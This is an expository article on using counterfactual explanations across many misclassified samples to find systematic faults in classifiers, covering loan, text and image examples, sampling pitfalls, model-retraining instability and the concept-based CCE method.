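# Using counterfactual explanations of many errors to find systematic faults in a model

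## What one counterfactual says about one wrong prediction

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, a model that rejected a loan application might have approved it if the applicant's stated income had been higher. Counterfactual explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. Much of the work on them is meant for people affected by a decision who want to know what to do differently next time.

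An auditor can also use counterfactual explanations to look for systematic faults in a model. For each of the model's mistakes, the auditor finds a small change to the input that would have made the model answer correctly. If the same change recurs across many mistakes, the model may be following a faulty rule, and repairing that rule may remove many mistakes at once. If the changes have nothing in common, the mistakes may be unrelated. This reasoning is limited because a single counterfactual explanation establishes fairly little.

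### The definition

The models in question are classifiers. A classifier f takes an input x, such as the entries on a form or the pixels of a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The decision boundary consists of the points where the assignment tips from one class to another. A misclassified sample is an input whose predicted class f(x) differs from its true class y. To explain the error, one looks for the nearest input x' that the model assigns to the true class:

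$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \; d(x, z) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(z) = y$$

Here d measures the distance between two inputs. Strictly, x' is the counterfactual, and the change from x to x' is the explanation. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) also makes this distinction.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. Their target could be any outcome the person would have preferred; an audit of errors sets it to the true class. To find x' they keep the model's weights w fixed and solve

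$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where y' is the target. The first term penalises a prediction that misses the target and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice one solves for x', raises λ, and repeats until the prediction comes close enough to y'.

A good deal hangs on d. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0 for race, in data where race is either 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 came out. Sensible results appeared once they divided the change in each feature k by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies in the data:

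$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the explanation easier to read.

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several standards. A counterfactual is valid if the model assigns it to the target class. This is part of the definition, but search procedures can fail, so *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) reports validity as the share of people for whom the procedure reached the desired prediction. A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures this by counting the changed features. It is plausible if it resembles inputs that occur in reality, which is harder to measure. *Fair Recourse for All* checks how well a neural network trained to restore corrupted inputs can reconstruct the counterfactual,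 while *CEL* (2026), a software library with a benchmark, estimates how likely the counterfactual is under a statistical model of the data.

A counterfactual can be valid and close to the original input without being plausible. In image classification, a barely visible change to the pixels is often enough to switch the predicted class. Such adversarial perturbations satisfy the formula, and Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether x' is a possible input matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

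### A loan model that rejects a good applicant

A hypothetical lender uses a classifier meant to approve applicants who will repay, based on their income, existing debts, length of credit history and form of employment ("salaried" or "self-employed"). The model rejects a creditworthy self-employed applicant. The auditor searches for the nearest application that the model would approve and finds one that differs from hers only in listing "salaried" instead of "self-employed". This counterfactual is valid and as sparse as possible. It is also plausible enough, since many salaried people have her income, debts and credit history.

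The finding is a local explanation, which concerns only one applicant, so it does not by itself show that the model is biased against the self-employed. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across the whole range of inputs, and opinions differ on how well local explanations lead to global ones. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability in language processing, holds that local evidence can give insight into global tendencies as it accumulates. Ley and colleagues argue that a single counterfactual may suggest that a model has no bias against a group when on balance it does, and they do not find it evident that many counterfactuals would lead to reliable conclusions. Wachter and colleagues themselves expected large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions would.

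Their law-school network gives a reason for the doubt. For five students, they asked what would have brought the predicted grade to the average. The counterfactuals changed only the exam score for the three white students, but changed both the exam score and race, from black to white, for the other two. An auditor who had seen only the first three would have found no sign that the network's predictions depended on race. So when a sparse counterfactual of this kind changes a feature, that is evidence that the prediction depended on it in that case, but a feature left unchanged may still have been relevant.

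*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) quantifies the difference between local and global explanations. The local relevance of a set of features K for an applicant is the probability that a random applicant with the same values on K receives the same prediction. The global relevance of K is the average of that probability over all applicants. In the paper's loan example, income alone may determine the prediction for one applicant but still have low global relevance, because the predictions for others depend on income and debt together.

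For the suspicion that an auditor has about the model as a whole, the useful word is reliance. A model relies on a feature if its prediction changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the size of this change the model intervention effect. For a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), it is

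$$P(y \mid X_i = 1, \mathbf{x}') - P(y \mid X_i = 0, \mathbf{x}')$$

where the model supplies both probabilities and **x**' in this formula stands for the values of all the other features. Averaged over a dataset, it becomes a statement about the model in general. A spurious feature is one that goes with the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. In the example that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses, waterbirds and landbirds tend to appear against different backgrounds, and a model can tell them apart by the background instead of the bird.

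### Four claims of growing scope

With the rejected applicant's counterfactual in hand, an auditor might want to assert any of the following:

1. Changing "self-employed" to "salaried" would correct this prediction.
2. The same change would correct most errors of this type.
3. The model relies on the form of employment generally.
4. This reliance is a fault, and it accounts for the errors.

Claim 1 is easy to test: the auditor changes the form of employment, runs the model again and checks whether it approves the application. But the claim does not establish that the form of employment was the only reason for the rejection. A somewhat higher income might also have led to approval. If so, both counterfactuals are true, and the choice of distance measure determined which one the auditor saw.

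An error type is a set of misclassified samples that share a true class and a predicted class, and sometimes a subgroup. Here it is the self-employed applicants who would repay but whom the model rejects. Claim 1 can hold for one of them while claim 2 fails for the group. Perhaps this applicant narrowly missed approval, and changing her employment to "salaried" raises her score just enough, whereas most of the others have short credit histories that lower their scores too much for any change of employment to offset.

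*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives a toy example with the same structure. A classifier suggests where to take a friend, given the weather and her favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema if she likes reading, but the mountain if she likes skiing. On a mild day, it suggests the cinema in both cases. Amgoud and Cooper prove that nearly all existing methods produce weak explanations of this kind, which guarantee a different prediction only for the instance being explained.

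So testing claim 2 requires the whole set of errors. The auditor makes the same change to each misclassified case and records the change's coverage, which is the share of cases whose prediction switches to the true class. The auditor may also want to check whether the pattern would hold in a different sample of cases. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) randomly splits the images that show one behaviour into two halves, lists the most frequent explanations in each half, and measures how far the two lists overlap. An explanation that is common in one half and rare in the other is probably on the list by chance.

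A change can have high coverage among the errors even if the model relies very little on that feature elsewhere. Suppose the model gives weight to the form of employment only when the credit history is shorter than two years, and nearly all the errors come from such applications. Switching to "salaried" then corrects most of the errors but has no effect on other applications, so claim 2 is true but claim 3 is false. High coverage can also mislead when the errors all lie close to the decision boundary, because almost any favourable change will correct most of them. An auditor who has tried only one change will think it special.

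Evidence for claim 3 therefore has to come from the whole population, including the applicants whom the model classified correctly. The auditor switches each applicant's employment status between self-employed and salaried, holds the rest of the form fixed, and averages the effect on the prediction. This average can be near zero even when the switch affects many applicants, because it may help some about as much as it harms others, so the auditor also has to look at the individual effects.

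### The model's output and the world

An auditor can test the first three claims by running the model, since they concern its output and not repayment. Writing "salaried" on the form changes the prediction but not the applicant's ability to repay. If she actually takes a salaried job, her chance of repaying may change, but so may her income, which the counterfactual held fixed.

Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual explanation to an account of why a person believes something. Somebody may trust a man because he is a Capricorn. It is then true that they would not have trusted him if he had a different star sign, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. One can state such a counterfactual without knowing or learning anything about causes in the world.

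König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the prediction switches, from improvement, where the underlying state of affairs changes. In their example, a hospital uses a model to predict from symptoms whether a visitor has Covid. Taking cough drops may switch the prediction, but it does not cure the infection. Confusing the two is common in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how applied business researchers move, usually without notice, from claims about how a feature affects the prediction to claims about how it affects the outcome.

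Cheng and colleagues set out conditions that would make that step legitimate. A non-zero average effect marks a direct cause of the outcome if the data faithfully reflect the causal structure, the model exactly reproduces the probabilities in the data, no relevant variable is missing, and no feature is caused by the outcome. Loan forms fall well short of these conditions because they omit relevant variables, such as whether a self-employed designer has one client or twenty, or whether an applicant has relatives who would help out in a bad month.

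This matters for claim 4, the only one of the four that depends on facts outside the model. Suppose the model relies on the form of employment everywhere, and self-employed people repay somewhat less often than salaried people with the same income, debts and credit history, because their earnings vary more from month to month. Then the reliance makes the predictions more accurate on the whole, and the model rejects some good applicants because it has incomplete information about them. In that case claim 3 is true, but it is at least doubtful that the model has a fault.

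It can be reasonable for a model to use the form of employment to predict default even if it does not itself cause anyone to default. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a correlation can be spurious in the statistician's sense of not being causal, and still be stable and useful. For example, the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the moon. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) describe an insurance model that predicts lower risk for drivers of minivans, since cautious people tend to drive them. Buying a minivan doesn't make anyone more cautious, but an insurer that reduced the model's reliance on the type of car might well predict risk less accurately. If the feature is legally protected, such as race, Wachter and colleagues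 point out that its influence on a decision does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because the law may recognise a justification.

The second half of Claim 4 can also fail. Suppose many self-employed applicants enter their monthly income in the box for annual income, and the model rejects them because their recorded income is so low. The model also gives a bonus for "salaried" that is large enough to get most of these applications approved, so the auditor's counterfactuals point to employment. The bonus may be unjustified, but the errors disappear once the lender corrects the income column, even though the model still relies on employment just as much.

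To show that the reliance is a fault, the auditor needs records of who repaid among applicants who differed only in employment, and a standard, legal or otherwise, for what a lender may consider. The records are hard to get because a lender observes repayment only from the people it lent to. To show that the reliance causes the errors, the auditor has to remove it, for instance by retraining the model, and check whether the errors disappear while the income column stays unchanged.

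## Choosing the errors and generating a counterfactual for each

The choice of errors and the method of generating counterfactuals can each create patterns that have nothing to do with the model. Some changes will recur if the choice of errors is biased or if the search procedure finds those changes more easily than others.

### Drawing the errors and checking their labels

The auditor starts from held-out data, which are labelled samples that the developers did not use for training. A model may have memorised part of its training data, so its errors there are few and unrepresentative. The hypothetical lender knows only whether its own borrowers repaid, so it needs applications from a time when the model did not decide who got a loan, such as the years when loan officers approved people by hand. Those records still leave out everyone the officers turned down.

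The auditor runs the model on these applications, lists the errors, and draws a random sample if there are too many to work through. The sample should be random because the later steps estimate the share of errors that a given change corrects. If one change corrects 60 of 100 randomly drawn errors, it probably corrects between 50% and 70% of all such errors. The auditor couldn't make that estimate from 100 errors chosen because they looked bad.

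Picking by hand also favours particular explanations. An auditor who scrolls through the lender's errors will notice the self-employed surgeon with an enormous income and pass over the shop assistant who narrowly missed approval. The surgeon's rejection is striking because her income, debts and credit history are all good, so her form of employment is almost the only thing a counterfactual could improve. In a collection of such cases, the counterfactuals would often change "self-employed" to "salaried", even if employment played a part in few of the lender's errors. Striking cases are still a good source of hypotheses, provided the auditor then tests those hypotheses on a random sample.

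Some of the apparent errors will turn out to be wrong labels, which make up a much larger share of the errors than of the data. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, and that the model gives the right answer for 95% of samples whether or not their labels are correct. Its answer is then right but differs from a wrong label in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% of all samples, and it makes a real mistake on a correctly labelled sample in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%. The model was therefore right in about 28% of the apparent errors.

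If an apparent error comes from a wrong label, its counterfactual shows how to make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose a clerk recorded some defaulters as having repaid, and the model rejected them because of their heavy debts. Their counterfactuals will reduce the debts, and the auditor may conclude that the model is too strict about debt. Whoever checks the labels should not see the model's predictions, and should get some correctly classified samples mixed in with the errors. If only the errors are checked, each correction can only turn an error into a success, and the model will look better than it is.

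### Grouping errors and setting half aside

The auditor next sorts the errors by true class and predicted class. A counterfactual for a good applicant whom the model rejected changes the inputs until the model approves, while one for a defaulter whom it approved changes them until the model rejects. If the two kinds were mixed, "higher income" and "lower income" would both recur, and the auditor would learn little from either.

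Subgroups can matter as much as classes when choosing errors. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Only 56 of the training images showed waterbirds on land, while the other combinations of bird and background had up to 20 times as many. A standard classifier got 88% of the test images right overall but 65% in the worst group. An auditor who pooled all the misclassified waterbirds would mix those on land, where the background may well have caused the error, with some on water, where it can't have.

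This grouping was possible because somebody had recorded the background of every photograph. Where no such record exists, automatic discovery can help. A typical procedure groups samples for which one of the model's last layers computes similar numbers, then lists the groups with unusually many errors. In the lender's data, it might find applicants with a short credit history and a recent change of address, a combination nobody had thought to check. But a clustering algorithm returns clusters from any data, and among fifty of them a few will have high error rates by chance. The clusters are also unnamed, so a person has to work out what their members share. And because the model computes similar numbers for the members of a cluster, their counterfactuals will tend to be similar too, whether or not a fault caused the errors.

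Before generating any counterfactuals, the auditor randomly splits the errors of each type into two halves and sets one aside for later testing. She will use the other half to find the change that recurs most. Because she picks that change from many candidates, its frequency in that half will probably overstate how common it is. Applications from the same person belong in the same half. If an error type has only thirty members, each half has fifteen, which is too few to show much, and the auditor may have to merge types or collect more data.

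### Rows of a table

To find a counterfactual for a row in a table, the auditor supplies the row, the model, the target class and a description of each column: whether it holds numbers or categories, what values it may take, and whether the search may alter it at all. The search returns a second row. Sadiku and colleagues work with images, but their formula suits any list of numbers:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}(x', \tilde{y}) - \tau\, \hat{q}(x', \tilde{y}) + \beta\, \|x' - x\|_0$$

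The set 𝒜 contains the inputs whose features all lie within the permitted ranges. The first term is the squared distance from the original. The loss ℒ is large when the model does not favour the target class ỹ, and q̂ estimates how common inputs like x' are within that class. The last term counts the changed features. The weights γ, τ and β set how much validity, plausibility and sparsity count in the search.

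Which columns to hold fixed depends on the purpose. Advice to a rejected applicant should hold her age and race fixed, since she can't change them, and *CEL* stores such settings with its datasets. An audit should not use these settings, because if race is fixed, no counterfactual will change it, however heavily the model relies on it. The auditor should free every column the model uses and set bounds only to exclude impossible values, like the negative grade averages that Wachter and colleagues ran into.

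The auditor should check each counterfactual in the original units, because many searches work on rescaled numbers and may return 2.4 dependants or an employment status partway between two categories. Rounding these values can undo the change in the model's prediction, so she has to run the model again on the rounded row. She should also check that the columns are consistent, because a search that changes them separately can give a 23-year-old a credit history of twenty years.

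No method does best on everything. *CEL* compares 14 methods on 18 datasets. The methods that stayed closest to the original rows sometimes produced counterfactuals in regions where real data are rare, and those that changed the fewest features produced less realistic rows than methods that model the data explicitly. Average computation time for methods that explain one case at a time ranged from about 12 to 474 seconds, which is a serious constraint for an audit that needs thousands of explanations.

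### Passages of text

Text has no columns whose values can be changed, so the procedure has to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five procedures on 1,000 samples from each of two datasets. One contains sentences from film reviews, which the classifier labels as positive or negative. The other contains pairs of a question and a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence answers the question. The classifier is BERT, a language model from 2018, trained further on each task.

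HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in each word, to choose the most effective replacements. CLOSS first uses a language model to suggest words that would fit the context, then chooses among them by their effect on the classifier. Polyjuice is a small language model trained on pairs of original and altered sentences. FIZLE prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-4-Turbo. Its guided version first prompts the model to identify the important words, then to edit some of them. McAleese and Keane measured how often the edits switched the classifier's label and how natural the edits were. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability.

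| Procedure | Reviews: label switched | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: label switched | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

The language models wrote the more natural text but often failed to switch the label, especially on the question task. Models far stronger than GPT-4-Turbo now exist and may do better, but a model can write well without information about which words affect this particular classifier's output. McAleese and Keane attribute the failures to the lack of access to the classifier's gradients. Running each edit through the classifier and giving the language model the result, so that it can try again, could partly make up for this.

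Edits that fail to change the classifier's label matter more for an audit than their number suggests, because discarding them may remove the errors that would have revealed the fault. A language model edits what matters to the meaning, so its edits tend to change the label when the classifier also responds to meaning. When the classifier responds to something odd, such as an actor's name, a sensible edit leaves the label unchanged.

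Errors also need a different instruction. Suppose the classifier labels "There isn't a dull moment in it" as negative. An editor told to turn a negative review into a positive one will have nothing to reverse, because the review is already positive. The auditor should instead ask for a minimal rewording that keeps the meaning and receives the right label, then check the classifier's new label, whether the meaning stayed the same, and whether the editor changed anything else. Language models often change more than they need to. Polyjuice's reviews had an average similarity of only 0.53 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical, and for the question task it often returned a question with no answer sentence. If an edit has several parts, the auditor can undo them one at a time to find which parts the label change depends on.

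### Images

Searching directly over pixels usually produces faint noise, so most recent methods use an image generator, a model that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a realistic picture. The auditor supplies a photograph, the classifier, the target class and a generator trained on similar photographs. An encoder converts the photograph into a code, and the method then searches for a nearby code whose picture the classifier assigns to the target class. The result is a new picture, and human viewers still have to work out what has changed in it.

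Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that an external encoder organises images in its own way, which need not match the classifier's. Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the features that the classifier itself computes just before its final decision. In that space the boundary between two classes is flat, so one can treat it as a mirror. If the photograph's features form the point z, D is its signed distance from the boundary and n is the unit vector at right angles to the boundary, then the points

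$$z_k = z - 2kD\,n, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

run from the original (k = 0) through the boundary (k = ½) to the mirror image (k = 1). A generator learns to turn each point into a picture, and the auditor can watch the picture change as the classifier's confidence shifts. The generator still has to fill in details that the features do not determine, so some of its influence remains.

The first check is again to run the classifier on the finished picture, because a picture can be close to the original without being a valid counterfactual. Of the methods Chowdhury and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, REVISE produced the pictures closest to the originals, but only 2% of them were valid. The second check is that nothing has changed except the intended feature. C3LT, an earlier method, could open or close the mouth in a portrait as intended, but it did not always keep the person recognisable,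 so a switch in the prediction may have been caused by something other than the mouth.

The visible change may also have no effect, and an invisible one may be what changes the classification. Chowdhury and colleagues test for this by blurring the picture slightly, which should remove faint noise, and classifying it again. For C3LT's digits, validity fell from 100% to 79%, and for those of another method, ExpGAN, from 100% to 61%. Mirror-CFE's stayed at 99%. A counterfactual that fails this test is suspect, but passing proves little, because the test seems to miss a good deal. On microscope images of blood cells, a method that only overlays noise still had 99% validity after blurring. So did Mirror-CFE's own pictures from just beyond the boundary, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe their blood-cell example as adversarial.

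### Patterns that come from the generator

Adversarial changes are a bigger problem for an audit than random noise, because they can recur. Sadiku and colleagues altered each bird photograph until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen target class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new classifier on the results. Since the labels no longer matched the visible birds, the new classifier could learn only from the alterations. When the alterations were adversarial, it still classified about 86% of unaltered test photographs correctly, close to the 88% from standard training. So these alterations carry information that classifiers use, and an auditor might find the same alteration across many errors without being able to say what it is.

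Asking for plausible changes helps with this but may have a side effect. When Sadiku and colleagues used plausible counterfactuals for the same experiment, the new classifier scored 76% on the worst group, compared with 57% to 62% with the usual adversarial methods and 65% with standard training. They conclude that it relied less on the background, which is good for training. But the plausible changes may have put more of the class information into the bird, and less into the background, than the original classifier used. An auditor would then underestimate how much the original classifier relied on backgrounds. The experiment was not designed to settle this.

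An implausible counterfactual causes a different problem. Far from its training data a model has to give some answer, and that answer may be an accident of how the training went. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a criterion to exclude such accidents. A counterfactual e is justified if a path leads from it to a correctly classified training sample a of the same predicted class without crossing the decision boundary. In symbols, there must be a continuous function h with

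$$h(0) = a, \quad h(1) = e, \quad f(h(t)) = f(e) \;\text{ for all } t \in [0,1]$$

Laugel and colleagues approximate this for a model that one can only query. They scatter many points around the sample, keep those that the model assigns to the other class, and link any two that are less than a small distance ε apart. A chain of links represents the path. If no chain connects a group of points to a suitable training sample, counterfactuals in that group are unjustified. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) connects such misleading counterfactuals with classifiers that overfit or generalise too far.

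Across four datasets, with two kinds of classifier on one of them, between 29% and 81% of the test samples had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, with the highest figure on data about criminal reoffending. Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on the samples where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 84% and 100% of the results were justified on the housing and reoffending data, but the share fell as low as 63% on a small dataset of flower measurements. Unjustified regions were therefore common in these tests, but the searches usually returned justified counterfactuals. They did not test high-dimensional data such as images. An unjustified counterfactual still describes the model correctly, and the region it lies in may itself be a defect, but the counterfactual is poor evidence of a rule that the model learned from real applicants.

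Plausible counterfactuals can still share a change just because the generator makes that change easily. McAleese and Keane ran Polyjuice on the film reviews with it set to produce negations. If an auditor did the same and found that adding or removing "not" corrected many errors, the pattern would come largely from the setting. Similarly, a portrait generator trained on many smiles and few hats will tend to change smiles. In tables, the distance measure has this effect, since columns whose changes add little distance will appear in more of the counterfactuals.

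Ties make this worse. Suppose a rejected applicant could get approval either by switching to "salaried" or by earning €6,000 more, and the distance measure counts the two changes as equal. A search that checks the columns in alphabetical order will try employment before income and stop there. If 300 applicants are in the same position, all 300 counterfactuals will change employment rather than income, purely because of the column order.

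### Retrained copies of the model

Training a neural network involves chance, for example in its starting weights, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured what this does to counterfactuals. They used six datasets in table form, on credit, seizures, heart monitoring and drug dosing. For each they trained a base network and generated counterfactuals for the validation samples with five existing methods. They then trained 100 more networks that differed only in the random seed, and another 100 that each lacked a single training example. The invalidation rate of a counterfactual x<sub>c</sub> is the share of retrained networks that classify it differently from the base network:

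$$IV(x_c, \Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \Theta}\; \mathbb{1}\!\left[F(x_c; \theta') \neq F(x_c; \theta)\right]$$

Here θ is the base network's weights and Θ is the distribution of weights that retraining produces. On German credit data, removing one training example invalidated between 20% and 41% of the counterfactuals, depending on the method, and changing the seed invalidated between 35% and 61%. The highest rate was 94%, which one method reached on the seizure data under both conditions. A method that searches only among realistic inputs did best overall, with rates between 0% and 35%.

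In a linear model, counterfactuals further from the original are less likely to be invalidated, because the boundary is straight and they lie deeper in the target region. A deep network's boundary bends, so moving away from one part of it can bring the input closer to another. Accordingly, distance explained very little of the variation in invalidation, at most 17% on one dataset and 6% or less on the other five.

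Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, found similar instability in a later, stricter test. Jabbari trained 12 small networks of the same design and looked for the nearest change that gave a favourable result on all 12. These changes were then tested on 50 more networks with different starting weights and different subsets of the features, and only 0% to 2% of cases had a favourable result on all 50. A low figure was likely, because one unfavourable result counted as failure and the nearest change stops just past the furthest of the 12 decision boundaries. Methods that went on to make the least favourable network's output as favourable as possible often did far better. On data about reoffending, with the larger of two limits on the size of the change, 92% of cases had a change that worked on all 12 networks and 90% had one that worked on all 50. On German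 credit data, the same approach achieved 94% on the 12 networks but only 20% on the 50.

Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that two equally accurate models may explain the same prediction differently. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which studies models that predict actions in traffic, recommends asking what reasons a good model could have instead of looking for the one true reason. More data may reduce the disagreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the training set grew.

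These figures are less of a problem for an auditor than they seem, because Black and colleagues tested whether the exact altered input keeps its prediction. If a second network also approves the applicant after a switch to "salaried", but only when her income rises by another €200, the altered input fails on that network even though the suggested change mostly works. Invalidation rates can also understate the problem, because they ignore how the retrained network classified the original input. If it already approved the original application, its approval of the altered one is no evidence that the change had any effect. A retrained copy supports the finding only if it makes the same error and the same change corrects it.

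### Remedies and their cost

The simplest protection against ties is to generate several different counterfactuals for each error, say five, and record every change that works. "Salaried" and "€6,000 more" then both appear. This takes about five times as long and makes each change more likely to recur by chance, so any comparison sample also needs five counterfactuals per case.

A change is less likely to be an artefact if two dissimilar methods both produce it. For table data, the auditor might combine a search over columns with a method that finds the most similar real applicant whom the model approved. For text, she might combine CLOSS with an instructed language model. However, two image methods that share a generator, or two table searches that share a distance measure, may agree for that reason. Keeping only the changes that both methods produce also discards any true change that only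 one of them can make.

Retraining a small network a hundred times is cheap, but for a large model even five copies may be out of reach, and an outside auditor may have neither the training data nor the code. A cheaper option is to look for sturdier counterfactuals in the one available model. Black and colleagues start from an ordinary counterfactual x and search within a small distance δ of it for the point

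$$\arg\max_{x' \in B(x, \delta)} \int_0^1 \sigma(t x')\, dt$$

where σ is the model's confidence in the target class. The integral averages that confidence along the line from an all-zero input to x', which favours points where the confidence is high and changes slowly. Invalidation fell to between 0% and 16%, and in many settings to zero. The price is larger changes. On one set of credit data the average distance from the original rose from between 0.11 and 0.32 to at least 1.71, and a counterfactual that alters an application so much says less about which part of it was decisive.

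Jabbari's method uses several models at once. It looks for the change within a budget δ that does best on whichever model is hardest to satisfy:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{i} \; \ell(h_i(x'), 1) \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x, x') \le \delta$$

The h<sub>i</sub> are the competing models, c is the cost of the change, and the loss ℓ is larger the less a model favours approval. The procedure repeatedly finds the best change for a weighted mix of the models, then increases the weight of the models with the highest loss under that change. Some cases drop out because no single change works for every model. For 24 linear models on German credit data and a budget of 2, a suitable change existed for 92.5% of cases on the average single model, but only 57.2% of cases had one change that worked for all 24. Raising the budget to 5 increased the method's success rate to 99.7%, but the changes were again larger.

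Counting only the changes that pass all these checks removes many artefacts, but it can also remove real faults. Most retrained copies will probably share a shortcut learned from the training data, but not a fault that arose by chance in the deployed model. That fault still affects decisions about people's loans, so it is better to record separately which changes hold in the deployed model and which also hold in other models.

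The checks also remove errors from the sample. Suppose the lender's auditor starts with 300 errors and finds valid counterfactuals for 270 of them. She judges 225 of these plausible, and 140 of those still hold on retrained copies of the model. If 98 of the 140 change the form of employment, that is 70% of the errors with a stable counterfactual but only about a third of the errors she drew. She should report both shares, because the other 160 errors may have different causes, or the search may have failed on them.

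## Explaining errors in terms of named concepts

To count recurring changes, an auditor must recognize when two counterfactuals contain the same change. This is easy with tables, because every change is to a named column. With images, two altered photographs of dogs may both look snowier than the originals, but different pixels have changed in each, so someone has to decide that the changes are alike. One solution is to list concepts in advance, such as "snow", "stripes" or "blurriness", and allow only changes that combine them.

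*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) presents CCE, a method that explains a model's errors in terms of named concepts. In the paper's example, a classifier mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog. CCE gives "stripes" a large positive score, meaning that adding stripes would make the right answer more likely, and "polka dots" a negative score, meaning that removing them would. The auditor needs access to the network's internals, but doesn't need the training data and doesn't have to retrain the model.

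### Giving each concept a direction

A neural network processes an image in layers, and CCE splits the network at one of them. The bottom part b turns the image x into a list of numbers b(x), called an embedding, and the top part t turns the embedding into a probability for each class. Abid and colleagues mostly used ResNet18, a fairly small image network, and split it just before its final layer. CCE changes only the embedding, so it never produces an altered image.

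For natural images they defined 170 concepts, many of them adapted from an existing collection called BRODEN. The concepts include objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). For each concept they collected 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The boundary of such a classifier is flat, and the unit vector c<sub>i</sub> at right angles to it is the direction of concept i, or its concept activation vector. The signed distance from the boundary,

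$$m_i(x) = c_i \cdot b(x) + \phi_i$$

measures how much of the concept an image has, with negative values for images that lack it.

They kept a concept only if its classifier was right on at least 70% of held-out images, which excluded "mouse" (68%) and "awning" (66%) and left 168 concepts. The threshold is lenient, since guessing would get about 50% right. They then multiplied each direction by the largest distance d<sub>i</sub><sup>max</sup> among the example images, so that adding one unit of "redness" adds as much redness as the reddest example contains. The scaled directions c̃<sub>i</sub> form the rows of a matrix C̃, the concept bank.

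### Solving for the correction

For a misclassified image with true class y, CCE searches for a list of weights w, one for each concept:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(y,\, t(b(x) + w\tilde{C})\big) + \alpha |w|_1 + \beta |w|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, falls as the model becomes more confident in the true class. The other two terms keep the weights small and the explanation sparse. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

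The limits on w exclude changes that make no sense for the image. If a photograph already shows snow, the weight for "snow" can't be positive, and if it shows none, the weight can't be negative. The search also can't add more of a concept than the examples contain, so the upper limit for an absent concept is

$$w_i^{\max} = \frac{d_i^{\max} - m_i(x)}{d_i^{\max}}$$

Suppose the snowiest example lies at a distance of 3 from the boundary and a photograph of a dog on a lawn lies at −1.5. The limit is then (3 + 1.5)/3 = 1.5, and adding 1.5 units moves the embedding by 4.5, which puts it level with the snowiest example. The lower limit for a concept that is present follows in the same way from the smallest distance among the examples. (The published formula for it divides by that smallest distance, which would make the limit positive, so this is probably a misprint.)

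The search uses projected gradient descent. Each round computes the prediction for the shifted embedding and its loss, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, with some momentum from earlier steps. Any weight that has crossed a limit is then reset to that limit. One image takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, so it is practical to run the search on thousands of errors.

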